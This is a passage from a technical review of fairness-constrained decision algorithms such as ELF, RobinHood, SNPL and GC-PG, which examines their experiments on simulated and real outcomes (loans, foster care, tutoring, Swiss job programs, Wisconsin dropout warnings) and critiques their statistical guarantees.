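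Valdrighi and colleagues examine whether this can make a fairer policy better for both sides. They minimize a weighted sum of the bank's loss and a measure of unfairness, and vary the weight on unfairness, $\lambda$, from 0 to 1. Before deployment, a higher weight never lowers the bank's loss. They then evaluate each policy again on the population that results from deploying it.

If a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 5, the bank breaks even on a first loan to an applicant whose probability of repayment is 5/6. If repaying raises the applicant's score to one that corresponds to a repayment probability of 0.90, a second loan earns 0.40 on average. Lending to this applicant is therefore worth $\tfrac56\cdot 0.40\approx 0.33$ in the next round, whereas refusing is worth nothing. The bank therefore gains by lending slightly below its break-even point, which also benefits an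 applicant who wants a loan.

In simulations with American credit scores, Valdrighi and colleagues measured unfairness as the refusal rate of the group that the bank refused more often. They assumed a default lowers a score by 150 points and varied the reward for repayment.

| Score gain from repayment | Smallest weight on fairness that is not worse for one side and no better for the other | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
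|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants did not change in any of the three cases. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead penalized the difference between the groups' refusal rates, the bank also raised the cut-off for white applicants. White applicants made up 88 percent of the population, and the lost business outweighed the gain from lending to more Black applicants.

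"Better for both sides" has a narrow meaning. The bank's result covers only the round after the population has changed, so it omits losses on the first loans. Those losses are small near the break-even point but increase as the cut-off falls. Applicants count as better off when the bank refuses fewer of them, whether or not the loans raise their scores. The simulations also assume that a refusal lowers a score by 50 points, which makes loans look better. If repayment adds 75 points, a loan leads to a higher expected score than a refusal whenever the repayment probability exceeds 44 percent. If a refusal left the score unchanged, as Liu and colleagues assumed, the threshold would be 67 percent.

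A bank that measures its success by accuracy can gain from harming applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which repayment never raises a score and default lowers it by 150 points. As the weight on fairness rose from zero, the bank lent to more Black applicants who were more likely to default than repay. Their scores fell, which made it easier for the bank to refuse them correctly the next time. The bank's accuracy improved, but the group's average qualification declined. The effect disappeared when the bank measured profit instead, because correctly refusing someone earns nothing.

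The methods differ widely in what they require and what they guarantee:

| Method | What it needs | Does it limit the probability of violation? |
|---|---|---|
| ELF (Weber and colleagues) | Records and an unchanged world | Yes, for each run |
| Shifty (Giguere and colleagues) | Records and the new population shares, or ranges for them | Yes, for each run |
| SPIN (Chandak and colleagues) | Records and a smooth trend from outside | Approximately, with many cases |
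| Seasonal weighting (Shimizu and colleagues) | Records and a recurring pattern | No |
| Forecasts of active change (Chandak and colleagues) | Records and a persistent structure | No |
| Performatively optimal models (Kehrenberg and colleagues) | Known reactions or exploration | Not in general |
| Cautious exploration (Wen and colleagues) | Exploration from a safe starting policy | Yes, over all rounds |
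| L-UCBFair (Yin and colleagues) | Exploration during use | Only for total violations |
| Fair-UCRL | Exploration during use | Only for total violations |
| Causal decomposition (Lear and Zhang) | Known dynamics or exploration | No |
| Investment policies (Jabbari and Wang) | Known dynamics | No |
| Fairness weights (Valdrighi and colleagues) | Known dynamics for one round | No |

With only past records, a bank cannot get an ELF-style guarantee from any of these methods about changes that its own decisions cause. Valdrighi and colleagues leave the task of learning the dynamics from historical data to future work. To measure effects such as competition between new shops, the bank could introduce the new classifier in randomly chosen towns and compare them with the others. Its sample size would then be the number of towns, not the number of applicants.

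## Controlled experiments with simulated and real outcomes

To measure how often an algorithm returns an unfair classifier, researchers have to run it many times and know the true effect of every classifier it returns. This is possible in a simulation but not at a bank, so Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of real people whose later outcomes were generated by a formula. Three other experiments used real outcomes: test scores after an online tutorial, responses to a company's text messages, and responses to reminders about prescriptions. Only the tutorial study combined real outcomes with a protected group and a limit on the probability of a violation.

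### Predicting jobs after foster care

Weber and colleagues used two datasets from the US National Data Archive on Child Abuse and Neglect. The Adoption and Foster Care Analysis and Reporting System describes young people and their time in care. The National Youth in Transition Database tracks their finances, education and well-being as they become independent. The classifier used five features about work and education to predict whether a person would have a full-time job after leaving care. The sensitive attribute was race, either white or Black.

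The features were real, but the researchers resampled the job labels so that the chance of having a job depended on both the features and race. The old classifier was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The delayed outcome was

$$I=\alpha\hat Y+(1-\alpha)N,$$

where $\hat Y$ is 1 for a positive prediction and 0 for a negative one, and $N$ is random noise. The noise has a mean of 2 for white youth and 1 for Black youth, and it varies more for Black youth. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the prediction matters. At $\alpha=1$ it decides the outcome completely, and at $\alpha=0$ it has no effect.

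ELF had to return a classifier under which each racial group's average outcome was at least as high as under the old classifier. The tolerance $\delta$ was 0.1 for each group, and a further constraint required at least 75 percent accuracy. ELF used the 60/40 split and the t bound described earlier. Weber and colleagues ran 500 trials and evaluated the returned classifiers on a much larger dataset that the algorithms had not used.

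They compared ELF with an ordinary logistic regression and with three kinds of algorithms that enforce static criteria: Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints, and the quasi-Seldonian classification algorithms of Thomas and colleagues. The criteria included equal rates of positive predictions, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, and both error-related criteria at once. These were the results at $\alpha=0.9$:

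| | ELF | The other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair to Black youth | Never | Always |
| Unfair to white youth | Never | Often or always |
| Returned a classifier | Never below 1,000 records, 91% of the time at 4,096 | Always, except the quasi-Seldonian algorithms |
| Accuracy with 1,000 records | 83% | Above 90% |

The quasi-Seldonian algorithms often needed fewer records than ELF to return a classifier, but the classifiers they returned never satisfied both outcome constraints. ELF's accuracy came closer to that of the other methods as the number of records grew.

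ELF returned no unfair classifiers in 500 trials, whereas a 10 percent failure rate would have produced about 50. This is strong evidence that the true rate in that setting is below 1 percent, so the guarantee held easily. The reason is probably that ELF's search leaves a wide margin and rarely proposes an unfair candidate. If so, the final test rarely had an unfair candidate to reject. A harder experiment would have run the test on candidates just below the threshold and measured the fraction that passed, which should be close to $\delta$.

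### What the constraint asks for

The formula makes the constraint much simpler than it looks. Let $p_t^{\beta}$ and $p_t^{\pi}$ be the shares of group $t$ that receive a positive prediction from the old and the new classifier. The group's average outcome under the new classifier is $\alpha p_t^{\pi}+(1-\alpha)\mu_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the mean of the noise. Since the threshold is the same expression for the old classifier, apart from sampling error, the noise means cancel and

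$$g_t(\pi)=\alpha\,(p_t^{\beta}-p_t^{\pi}).$$

For any $\alpha$ above zero, the constraint therefore requires only that each group receive at least as many positive predictions as before. A positive prediction helps a person who will not find a job as much as one who will, so a classifier that gives everybody a positive prediction satisfies the constraint. The accuracy requirement keeps ELF from choosing such a classifier. The lower noise mean for Black youth also has no effect on the constraint, although it looks like a disadvantage that the algorithm should address.

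ELF was not given the formula, so it had to infer from noisy outcomes that more positive predictions would meet the constraint. This tests the weighting, the search and the confidence bound together. But the foster-care experiment had only one effect to find, and it was the same for everyone. In the loan example from earlier sections, loans help high-score applicants and hurt low-score ones, so an algorithm has to determine whom to approve as well as how many.

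The formula also assumes that a positive prediction is good for people. Weber and colleagues motivate the experiment by saying that predictions about employment might influence who receives additional financial aid. But an agency might well give the aid to those it expects to stay unemployed, and a positive prediction would then cost a young person money. ELF could discover whether positive predictions help or hurt if it had records of real outcomes, but in this experiment the outcomes came from a formula that already assumed they help.

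The simulation also satisfies the assumptions behind the guarantee. The outcome depends on the prediction, not on which classifier made it, no loan officer or caseworker acts on unrecorded information, and nothing changes between the collection of the records and the use of the new classifier. The experiment therefore shows that ELF controls its error rate when its assumptions are true. Simulated outcomes can't provide evidence about whether those assumptions are true of a foster care agency.

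### Why the static methods failed

The static criteria do not take the old classifier into account. If it gave positive predictions to 40 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, a new classifier that gives them to 30 percent of each group satisfies demographic parity exactly but violates both outcome constraints. The criteria based on error rates have the same limitation, because two groups can have equal error rates at many different rates of positive predictions.

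This explains why the methods could fail, but not why they failed Black youth every time. One possible reason is that the old classifier drew its predictions at random from its probabilities, while ordinary classifiers predict the more likely label. Suppose a fifth of a group has a 90 percent chance of a job and the rest have a 10 percent chance. Random draws give $0.2\cdot0.9+0.8\cdot0.1=26$ percent of the group a positive prediction, while predicting the more likely label gives only 20 percent. In a group with the proportions reversed, the share rises from 74 to 80 percent. Switching from random to fixed predictions would therefore be enough on its own to hurt whichever group has poorer job prospects.

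The same example shows where ELF's loss of accuracy could come from. A classifier that predicts the more likely label for each person is right 90 percent of the time. To bring the share of positive predictions in the first group back to 26 percent, it has to give them to another 6 percent of the group, who each have a 10 percent chance of a job. Its accuracy for that group then falls to about 85 percent.

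The comparison with static methods supports the claim that static criteria do not protect later outcomes. It is weaker evidence about ELF as an algorithm, because the other methods were not given the outcomes or designed to protect any group's average outcome. Stricter comparisons would have tested ELF against a method with the same constraint but no confidence bound, and against a static rule that each group's rate of positive predictions must not fall. In this simulation that rule is equivalent to the outcome constraint, and a bank could check it without waiting for outcomes. ELF's advantage is that it works even when its user does not know that such a rule exists.

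### Weaker effects

Weber and colleagues repeated the experiment with $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. ELF never returned an unfair classifier. It returned a classifier less often as $\alpha$ fell, but with enough records it returned one for every $\alpha$ above zero. The accuracy of the returned classifiers fell from 90 to 84 percent as $\alpha$ approached zero.

A simplified version of the experiment explains both trends. Suppose the old classifier gives a positive prediction to half of the Black youth at random, and a new one gives it to 60 percent of them. The noise has a mean and a standard deviation of 1, and we treat the threshold as known. The last column shows how many test records from the group the new classifier needs to have a 50 percent chance of passing with the t bound at $\delta=0.1$.

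| $\alpha$ | Effect of a positive prediction | Standard deviation of the noise | Test records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 276 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14,800 |

At $\alpha=0.9$, a positive prediction changes the outcome by nine standard deviations of the noise. Few social programs have effects this large relative to the noise. The setting with $\alpha=0.1$ is more like a loan or a training course, whose effect is small compared with everything else that happens to a person. The 91 percent return rate at 4,096 records comes from the easier setting, $\alpha=0.9$, so it is a poor guide to how many records a bank would need.

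With a fixed number of records, a weaker effect requires a larger change in the classifier's predictions. With 1,000 test records from the group, raising the rate of positive predictions by about two percentage points is enough at $\alpha=0.9$. At $\alpha=0.1$, even giving everyone a positive prediction leaves less than a 50% chance of passing. Between these extremes, ELF has to make more positive predictions than the constraint requires, many of them wrong, so its accuracy falls.

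### A tutorial with real test scores

Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood, ELF's forerunner, with people they recruited for an online study. Each participant received one of two tutorials, chosen at random, and then took a test. The algorithm had to learn from these records which tutorial to assign, with the test score as the reward and a tolerance of 0.05. They also studied a deliberately biased tutorial to see what the algorithms would do when the choice that looked best overall was bad for one group.

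Suppose four fifths of the users belong to group B and the rest to group A. An ordinary tutorial leads to an average score of 6 out of 10 in both groups. A biased one leads to 8 in group B and 3 in group A. Its overall average is $0.8\cdot8+0.2\cdot3=7$, so an algorithm that maximizes the average score assigns it to everyone, and group A loses three points. A constraint on group A's average rules this out. (These scores are invented, but any small group faces the same danger, because its losses count for little in an overall average.)

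The study avoids several problems that arise with a bank's records. The two tutorials were assigned at random with known probabilities, so no unrecorded fact about a user could have influenced which one they saw. The outcomes came from real people rather than from a formula that fixed in advance which tutorial would help whom.

With real outcomes, however, the researchers don't know the true effect of a policy. Metevier and colleagues used 80 percent of the tutoring data for training and the remaining 20 percent for evaluation. Within the training data, RobinHood used 40 percent to choose a candidate and 60 percent for its safety test. For this experiment they computed confidence bounds with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the records and measures how much the estimate varies among them. The bootstrap usually needs far fewer records than Hoeffding's inequality, but like the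 t bound it is only approximately valid in small samples.

One method in the comparison enforced the fairness constraint only on the sample, accepting a policy if the estimate from its records met the constraint, with no margin for error. The foster-care experiment lacks this comparison, in which the two methods have the same fairness constraint and differ only in how much certainty they require.

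The loan example shows how much the margin can matter. Suppose a classifier gives group A a mean of 0.52, below the threshold of 0.53, and is tested on 1,000 records from the group. A test like RobinHood's, with a tolerance of 0.05, accepts this classifier about 1.4 percent of the time. A method that only checks whether the estimate reaches 0.53 accepts it about 29 percent of the time, and more often if the method reuses the records from the search.

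Metevier and colleagues report that RobinHood produced fair policies in the tutoring study and in two further tests, on German credit data and on criminal recidivism data released by the news organization ProPublica. Its performance was competitive with that of other algorithms that learn from one-step decisions. The tutoring study had 30 trials, too few to check a 5 percent limit closely. An algorithm with a true violation rate of 5 percent would have no violations in 30 trials about 21 percent of the time. With a true rate of 10 percent, twice the limit, this would happen about 4 percent of the time.

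A reviewer for the conference that published the work by Metevier and colleagues raised a different objection, that the paper relied too much on the language of fairness when its real contribution was a way to make sure that a model has certain statistical properties. The objection also applies to ELF. An algorithm can make it very likely that a group's average score stays above a threshold, but it cannot determine whether the threshold is just or whether the score measures anything that matters to the people in the group. For example, it is doubtful that a test taken immediately after a tutorial is a good measure of what they will remember in a year.

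### Text messages and a larger choice of policies

SNPL adds noise when it selects policies so that it can use the same records for the final test. Cho and colleagues tested it on data from a large consumer technology company. The company had run a randomized trial that assigned each user to one of two treatments with equal probability, and it recorded the cost of sending text messages and how many users stayed with the service. A policy decides which users get which treatment. The researchers required that, compared with giving everyone the same treatment, retention not fall and costs rise by no more than 50 percent. They permitted an error probability of 10 percent.

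Cho and colleagues drew samples of various sizes, with replacement, from the roughly 13,000 observations they had not used to build their list of policies, and ran each algorithm on 300 samples. They compared SNPL with two standard approaches. One splits the records into a part for choosing a policy and a part for testing it, as ELF does. The other, the Bonferroni correction, tests every policy on all the records but makes each test stricter to account for the number of policies.

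With bounds that are valid at any sample size, SNPL returned a policy other than the baseline in 99.3 percent of runs with 12,000 records, compared with 34 percent for the best competitor. SNPL's average gain in retention was 150 percent larger than the best competitor's. With bounds based on a normal approximation, all methods needed fewer records and SNPL's lead was smaller. At 1,000 records, SNPL returned a policy about 50 percent more often than the next best method. At 4,000 records, the Bonferroni correction produced a larger gain in retention than SNPL.

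As the discussion of SNPL's noise showed, its shortlist of ten policies must have been close to a random selection at these sample sizes. That fits the results if many of the listed policies were good. If policies passed independently of each other, a random ten would include at least one that passes in 99.3 percent of runs when about 39 percent of the whole list can pass. Cho and colleagues also constructed an artificial example in which differences between policies were easier to detect, and there SNPL did much worse than its competitors:

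| Number of policies | SNPL | Bonferroni correction | Split with 25% for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 20% | 54% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 54% | 51% |
| 500 | 19% | 63% | 47% |

The percentages show how often each method returned a policy other than the baseline. Cho and colleagues use the example to illustrate that SNPL is meant for noisy data and long lists of policies. A bank with a short list of clearly different policies would do better with one of the older methods.

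Neither SNPL nor the Bonferroni correction ever returned a policy that violated the limits on cost or retention. Splitting the data kept the error rate below 10 percent in samples of more than 500 records. In smaller samples, the error rate reached 44 percent with the normal approximation when three quarters of the records were used to choose the policy. With 500 records, that split leaves only 125 for the test.

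Cho and colleagues calculate that figure only from runs that returned a new policy, but the guarantee covers all runs, so the method may still have met it. If the method had returned a new policy in 20 percent of runs, and 44 percent of those policies violated the limits, the overall error rate would be 8.8 percent, within the permitted 10. For a company that has just received a policy, though, the 44 percent is more relevant, for the same reason as with ELF's tolerance.

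The violation rates also depend on Cho and colleagues' estimates of the policies' effects, since nobody knows the real effects. The experiment shows how the methods behave on samples from a real and very noisy set of outcomes, but not whether the chosen policy would have the same effect on next year's users. And although retention develops over time, the limits protected only the company's costs and its overall retention, so a policy could have passed while driving away most users in a minority group.

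### Prescription reminders without a randomized trial

The reminder study in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* compares women and men. It uses records of 320,120 reminders to patients to pick up a prescription, with 1,578 features and twelve possible sending times. The study aimed to choose the sending time that would get the most patients to respond without widening the gap between the two groups. The method tested, GC-PG, penalizes a gap above a chosen limit but does not bound the probability of exceeding that limit.

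| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the records | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| New policy without a constraint | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| New policy from GC-PG | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

On these figures, the unconstrained policy helps both groups, but women more. Compared with that policy, GC-PG does one percentage point worse for women and two points better for men, which keeps the gap between them at its original size. If the sending times were random, chance probably wouldn't explain the difference between the two policies. Even if only one record in twelve matched the time a new policy would choose, the standard error of the gap would be about half a percentage point.

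But the pharmacy system sent each message as soon as the medication was ready, not at a random time. Guo and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for random timing. That may be reasonable if prescriptions become ready at haphazard times, but it is wrong if the time of day is related to the type of patient. Suppose people with chronic illnesses order refills that are ready every morning, and they nearly always collect them. Morning messages would then appear to work well, even though moving everyone's message to the morning would achieve little. The 1,578 features may capture much of this difference, but the large number of records (320,120) does not correct for whatever they miss.

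Reporting the outcome to two decimal places also overstates its certainty. Guo and colleagues define the reward as whether the patient picked up the prescription, but they say the records contain click responses and call the result an engagement rate. A click is an early proxy for a pickup, which is itself a proxy for better health. If women click more often than men but collect their medicine equally often, closing the gap in clicks could create a gap in pickups. The figures for the two new policies are estimates from old records, because Guo and colleagues did not send messages under either policy.

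### Comparing the cautious and the less cautious method

Guo and colleagues also compared GC-PG with RobinHood, using ordinary classification data that they turned into records of decisions. An artificial old policy picks a label for each person, and the reward is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't. Since the correct labels are known, they can calculate any new policy's reward. The table shows average rewards over 30 runs, with the gap between groups in brackets, for an old policy that picked labels at random.

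| Data, groups and limit on the gap | No constraint | RobinHood | GC-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, by education, 0.03 | 0.526 (0.086) | 0.137 (0.024) | 0.521 (0.033) |
| Drug use, by education, 0.05 | 0.526 (0.086) | 0.501 (0.035) | 0.533 (0.036) |
| Income, by gender, 0.07 | 0.792 (0.165) | 0.757 (0.083) | 0.801 (0.061) |
| Exam grades, by parents' education, 0.07 | 0.611 (0.138) | 0.507 (0.042) | 0.612 (0.049) |

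In the first row, RobinHood's policy is right 13.7 percent of the time, while random guessing among the four labels would be right about 25 percent of the time. This is the case discussed earlier, where the records are too few to confirm a gap below 0.03 and RobinHood's search only minimizes the upper bound on the gap. A policy that is nearly always wrong makes this bound small, because rewards that are almost all zero differ little between groups and have little variance. When the limit is 0.05 instead of 0.03, the reward rises to 0.501.

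This supports the claim that RobinHood can be far too conservative, but a user of the full algorithm would probably never have seen the policy in the first row. RobinHood is supposed to return No Solution Found when its candidate fails the safety test, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often that happened. Their results suggest that the comparison includes candidates the test should have rejected. An algorithm that keeps violations rare should not exceed the limit on average, but across 15 cases (five main combinations of data and groups, each with three old policies), RobinHood's average gap exceeded the limit in 5 and GC-PG's in 6. Small evaluation sets could explain some of the excess in the drug data, but the income data have 48,759 records, and the gap between men and women there still reached 0.095 with a limit of 0.07.

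GC-PG found policies with higher rewards, usually close to those of the unconstrained method. It would be the better choice for a user who can accept a gap somewhat above the limit, but anyone who needs the limit to hold would still have to add a separate test.

### What a test of delayed outcomes would take

The main experiments differ in almost every respect that matters for a lender:

| Study | Outcome | Were past decisions random? | Delay | Violations | How often it returned a new policy |
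|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF, foster care | Simulated | Yes, in the simulation | None | None in 500 trials | 91% with 4,096 records |
| RobinHood, tutoring | Real test scores | Yes | Test follows tutorial | Limit of 5%, 30 trials | May return No Solution Found |
| SNPL, text messages | Real costs and retention | Yes | Not stated | None in 300 runs | 99.3% with 12,000 records |
| GC-PG, reminders | Real clicks or pickups | No | Not stated | Not measured | Always |

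None of these experiments followed a protected group for years after a decision, which is the situation ELF was designed for. A bank could run such a study by randomly assigning applicants to the old or the new classifier and looking up their savings two years later. In the loan example, where the new classifier raises group A's mean from 0.53 to 0.565, a simple comparison would need about 2,500 group A applicants under each classifier for an 80 percent chance of confirming the improvement. The paired estimate needs only 226 test records, but the trial would not depend on logged probabilities, overlap, or the absence of hidden confounders, so it could reveal a mistake in any of these assumptions.

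Such a trial would check only one classifier, so it could not check the tolerance, which concerns how often the algorithm goes wrong over many sets of records. To support a violation rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need at least 59 independent runs without a violation, each followed by its own two-year trial. Simulation is therefore the only practical way to count violations. The trial is still the better way to find out whether a bank's records satisfy the assumptions built into the simulation.

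## Evidence from classifiers in use

No published study up to late 2026 appears to report that an institution used ELF, or any algorithm with a similar guarantee about delayed outcomes, to make real decisions about people, so the evidence from practice is indirect. Three studies of real records cover job programs in Switzerland, dropout warnings in Wisconsin and exercises in online tutoring systems. They help show whether institutions hold the data these methods need, and how much predictions and the decisions based on them change people's lives.

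### Job programs in Switzerland

Public employment services in several countries predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and use the predictions to decide whom to help. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, estimated how using such predictions would affect the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men in Switzerland. They used records of 64,296 people from German-speaking cantons who registered as unemployed in 2003, and simulated new policies on half of them. In that half, 43.6 percent of the women and 39.7 percent of the men became long-term unemployed, meaning here that they were out of work for 12 months after their program started or would have started.

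There was no old classifier. Caseworkers chose at their own discretion between six programs and no program, so Zezulka and Genin had to estimate the probability of each choice. They prove that the share of group $a$ with outcome $y$ under a new policy is

$$\sum_{x,d}P_{\text{old}}(y\mid a,x,d)\,P(x\mid a)\,P_{\text{new}}(d\mid a,x),$$

where $x$ stands for a person's features and $d$ for the program. Multiplying and dividing each term by $P_{\text{old}}(d\mid a,x)$ turns this into an average over the records, weighted by $P_{\text{new}}/P_{\text{old}}$. This is the importance weight again, and the assumptions are also close to those of Weber and colleagues. The new policy may make only decisions that caseworkers sometimes made for similar people, each program must work as well as before, and there must be no hidden confounder. The last assumption is more believable here than in most lending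 files, because the records include each caseworker's own rating of the client's job prospects.

In the simulation, the employment service ranks people by predicted risk and assigns program places in that order until none are left. Zezulka and Genin compared an ordinary risk score with two that had been adjusted under a static criterion to be more alike for women and men. The table shows long-term unemployment rates, in percent, when each person gets the best program that still has room.

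| Risk score | Women | Men | Gap | Gap with five times as many places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual records) | 43.6 | 39.7 | 3.9 | |
| No fairness constraint | 40.4 | 37.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Demographic parity | 40.8 | 36.8 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Equal opportunity | 40.9 | 36.8 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Women have higher predicted risks on average, so the ordinary score gives them more places in effective programs. The static criteria lower women's scores toward men's, so some of those places go to men instead. Static criteria also failed to protect later outcomes in the foster-care experiment, but the damage here is milder. Under all three scores, both women and men do better than in the records, so each policy would meet a constraint that neither group be worse off than before. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the criteria do women relative harm but no active harm.

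The result could be different if the constraints covered other groups. If the service fills the places in order of risk but assigns each person a program at random, long-term unemployment falls for women, men and foreigners but rises from 35.7 to 35.9 percent among Swiss citizens. A bank or agency that protects only the groups it considers disadvantaged would not notice such an increase.

Zezulka and Genin also write that the static criteria undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall, but their figures do not support this. The overall rate is 38.6 percent with all three scores in the table. In the other simulations with baseline or fivefold capacity, the criteria change the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points and sometimes lower it.

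The differences between policies are also less certain than the reported decimals imply. Vocational training was one of the two most effective programs, lowering the risk of long-term unemployment by an estimated 11 percentage points, but only 858 people took it, about 1 in 75. Its importance weights are therefore large, and even the unweighted share of its participants who stayed unemployed has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The simulation also seems to use the same estimates to choose programs and to evaluate them, which makes the chosen programs look better than they are. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects.

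### A dropout warning in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used a classifier called the Dropout Early Warning System to predict whether middle school students would finish high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) analyzed its predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders whose graduation outcomes became available years later.

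The system gave each student an estimated probability of graduating on time and a margin of error, about 0.03 for nearly everyone. It labeled a student high risk if the probability plus the margin was below 0.785. With a margin of 0.03, a student with a probability of 0.754 was high risk, and one with 0.756 was moderate risk. Two such students hardly differ except in their label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off measures the label's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Perdomo and colleagues compared students within 0.01 of the cut-off, fitting a straight line on each side, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

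| Comparison | Students | Estimated effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High instead of moderate risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| The same, within 0.02 of the cut-off | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| The same, non-White students only | 1,086 | +1.8 | −7.0 to 10.7 |
| Moderate instead of low risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

All four intervals include zero. Perdomo and colleagues say the results are insensitive to the window's width, but the main estimate halves when the width doubles. The figures for non-White students are little evidence of whether the system helped the groups it was partly meant to help.

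A label can only help if a school acts on it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. The records therefore don't show whether a school ignored the warning or responded with tutoring that didn't work. Old outcomes are also a poor guide to future ones, because the same label would have a different effect if schools responded differently.

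ELF could not use these records, because the fixed cut-off leaves no overlap. The state retrained its models every year, so similar students in different years could get slightly different predictions. Perdomo and colleagues used this variation for a second test. If the predictions had changed outcomes, adding them to a model that already has the features should improve its forecasts of graduation. The model ranked a random graduate above a random non-graduate 86.3 percent of the time with the predictions and 86.2 percent without them. This is no sign of an effect, though the variation between years may have been too small to reveal one.

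The state would have learned far more by randomly giving half of the students near the cut-off a high-risk label. At the precision of the main comparison, a study needs about 6,100 students near the cut-off, or 13 years of eighth graders, for an 80 percent chance of confirming an effect of 4.8 points. Fitting a slope on each side doubles the standard error. A randomized trial would have needed only about 1,500 students, and a single year could have supplied them, since about 3,900 students in each grade are at moderate risk. Such a trial would also be easier to defend than randomizing loan or bail decisions, because it would only decide which of several similar students a school looks at first.

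The Wisconsin case also shows a problem with using accuracy as ELF's objective. The classifier predicts on-time graduation, which is also the delayed outcome. If a warning leads a school to help a student who then graduates, the warning counts as an error. Maximizing accuracy would therefore discourage the warnings that work. ELF allows other objectives, so a school system could maximize the estimated graduation rate instead.

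Accuracy can also mislead in comparisons between groups, because the group with more accurate predictions is not necessarily better off. The system's probabilities were more accurate for non-White students than for White students, and it underestimated White students' chances of graduating by more. Among students who graduated 80 percent of the time, White students had a score of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. All of them would be labeled high risk, but a school working through its list from the lowest score upward would reach the White students first.

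Perdomo and colleagues doubt that schools need individual predictions. They trained one model on all features and another only on features of schools and districts, such as income and average test scores. Among the 11 percent of students ranked most at risk by each model, 61 percent graduated on time for the full model and 68 percent for the school and district model. If help raises every student's chance of graduating by five points, it does equally well in either group. A group's average outcome then depends only on how many of its members get help, as it did under the outcome formula in the foster-care simulation. It is uncertain whether help has the same effect on everyone, because the estimates for subgroups are imprecise.

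### Exercises chosen by a tutor

Tutoring software makes many small decisions and sees the results within minutes. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, used four sets of logs, with between 98,000 and 3 million answers, to learn how difficult a student's next exercise should be. They estimated the old policy's probabilities from the logs in three steps:

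1. Fit a Rasch model, which gives each student a proficiency $z$ and each exercise a difficulty $d$, and sets the probability of a correct answer to $1/(1+e^{-(z-d)})$.
2. For each round (all students' first exercises, then all second exercises, and so on), fit a normal distribution of the assigned difficulty, given proficiency.
3. Use the height of this curve at the recorded difficulty as the denominator of the importance weight.

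The second step failed in some rounds. Pix, a system that teaches digital skills, started every student with the same exercise, so the first round had no variation to learn from, and Girard and colleagues excluded it. They also dropped three rounds of RoboMission, a set of programming puzzles, where the normal distribution fitted very badly, probably because the difficulties clustered around two levels.

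The reward was zero for a wrong answer, and for a correct answer it increased with the difficulty of the exercise. On students held out from training, the best new policies improved the self-normalized estimate of this reward by 39 percent for Pix, 24 and 23 percent for two other sets of logs, and 7 percent for the 2009 logs from the ASSISTments platform. The old ASSISTments system had barely adapted the difficulty to the student, so its logs contained little evidence about policies that do.

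The 2009 logs also show the risk of relying on a model of outcomes. According to the Rasch model, the best policy would raise the average reward from 0.65 to 0.79. But that policy's average reward, estimated from the weighted records, is only 0.54, below the old policy's 0.64.

The published results allow a check on the estimated probabilities. Dividing the ordinary weighted estimate by the self-normalized one gives the average weight, which should be close to 1. It is about 1.08 for the best policy on the 2015 ASSISTments logs and 0.91 for the best policy on Pix. The average weight was 0.82 when Girard and colleagues used all rounds to estimate the value of Pix's own final-round policy. With about 600,000 test answers, a shortfall this large suggests that the fitted probabilities are wrong or that early rounds overlap too little with late ones. An error of this size may not eliminate the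 estimated gain of 39 percent, but it would make a guarantee based on these weights unreliable.

Girard and colleagues warn that the effective sample size falls when a new policy departs far from the old one, though they do not report by how much. The usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

In the loan example, the weights for group A reduce the effective sample from 1,000 records to about 897. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$, shifting the average difficulty by $\Delta$ reduces the effective sample to a fraction $e^{-\Delta^2/s^2}$ of its original size. A shift of one standard deviation leaves 37 percent. A shift of two leaves 1.8 percent, which would reduce 600,000 answers to about 11,000. The true figure would be lower because answers by the same student are not independent.

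None of this work concerns delayed outcomes. The reward measures success on the current exercise, and Girard and colleagues say it does not directly measure learning. They estimated each student's proficiency from the complete log, including answers given after the decision, which a tutor could not have known when making it. They did not compare groups of students or limit the probability of harm.

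### Real effects are small

The simulations and the field studies can be compared by dividing the effect of a decision by the standard deviation of the outcome among people who receive the same decision.

| Setting | Effect | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster-care simulation, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Foster-care simulation, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Vocational training in Switzerland | 11 points | about 49 points | 0.22 |
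| High-risk label in Wisconsin | 4.8 points, possibly zero | about 38 points | 0.13 |

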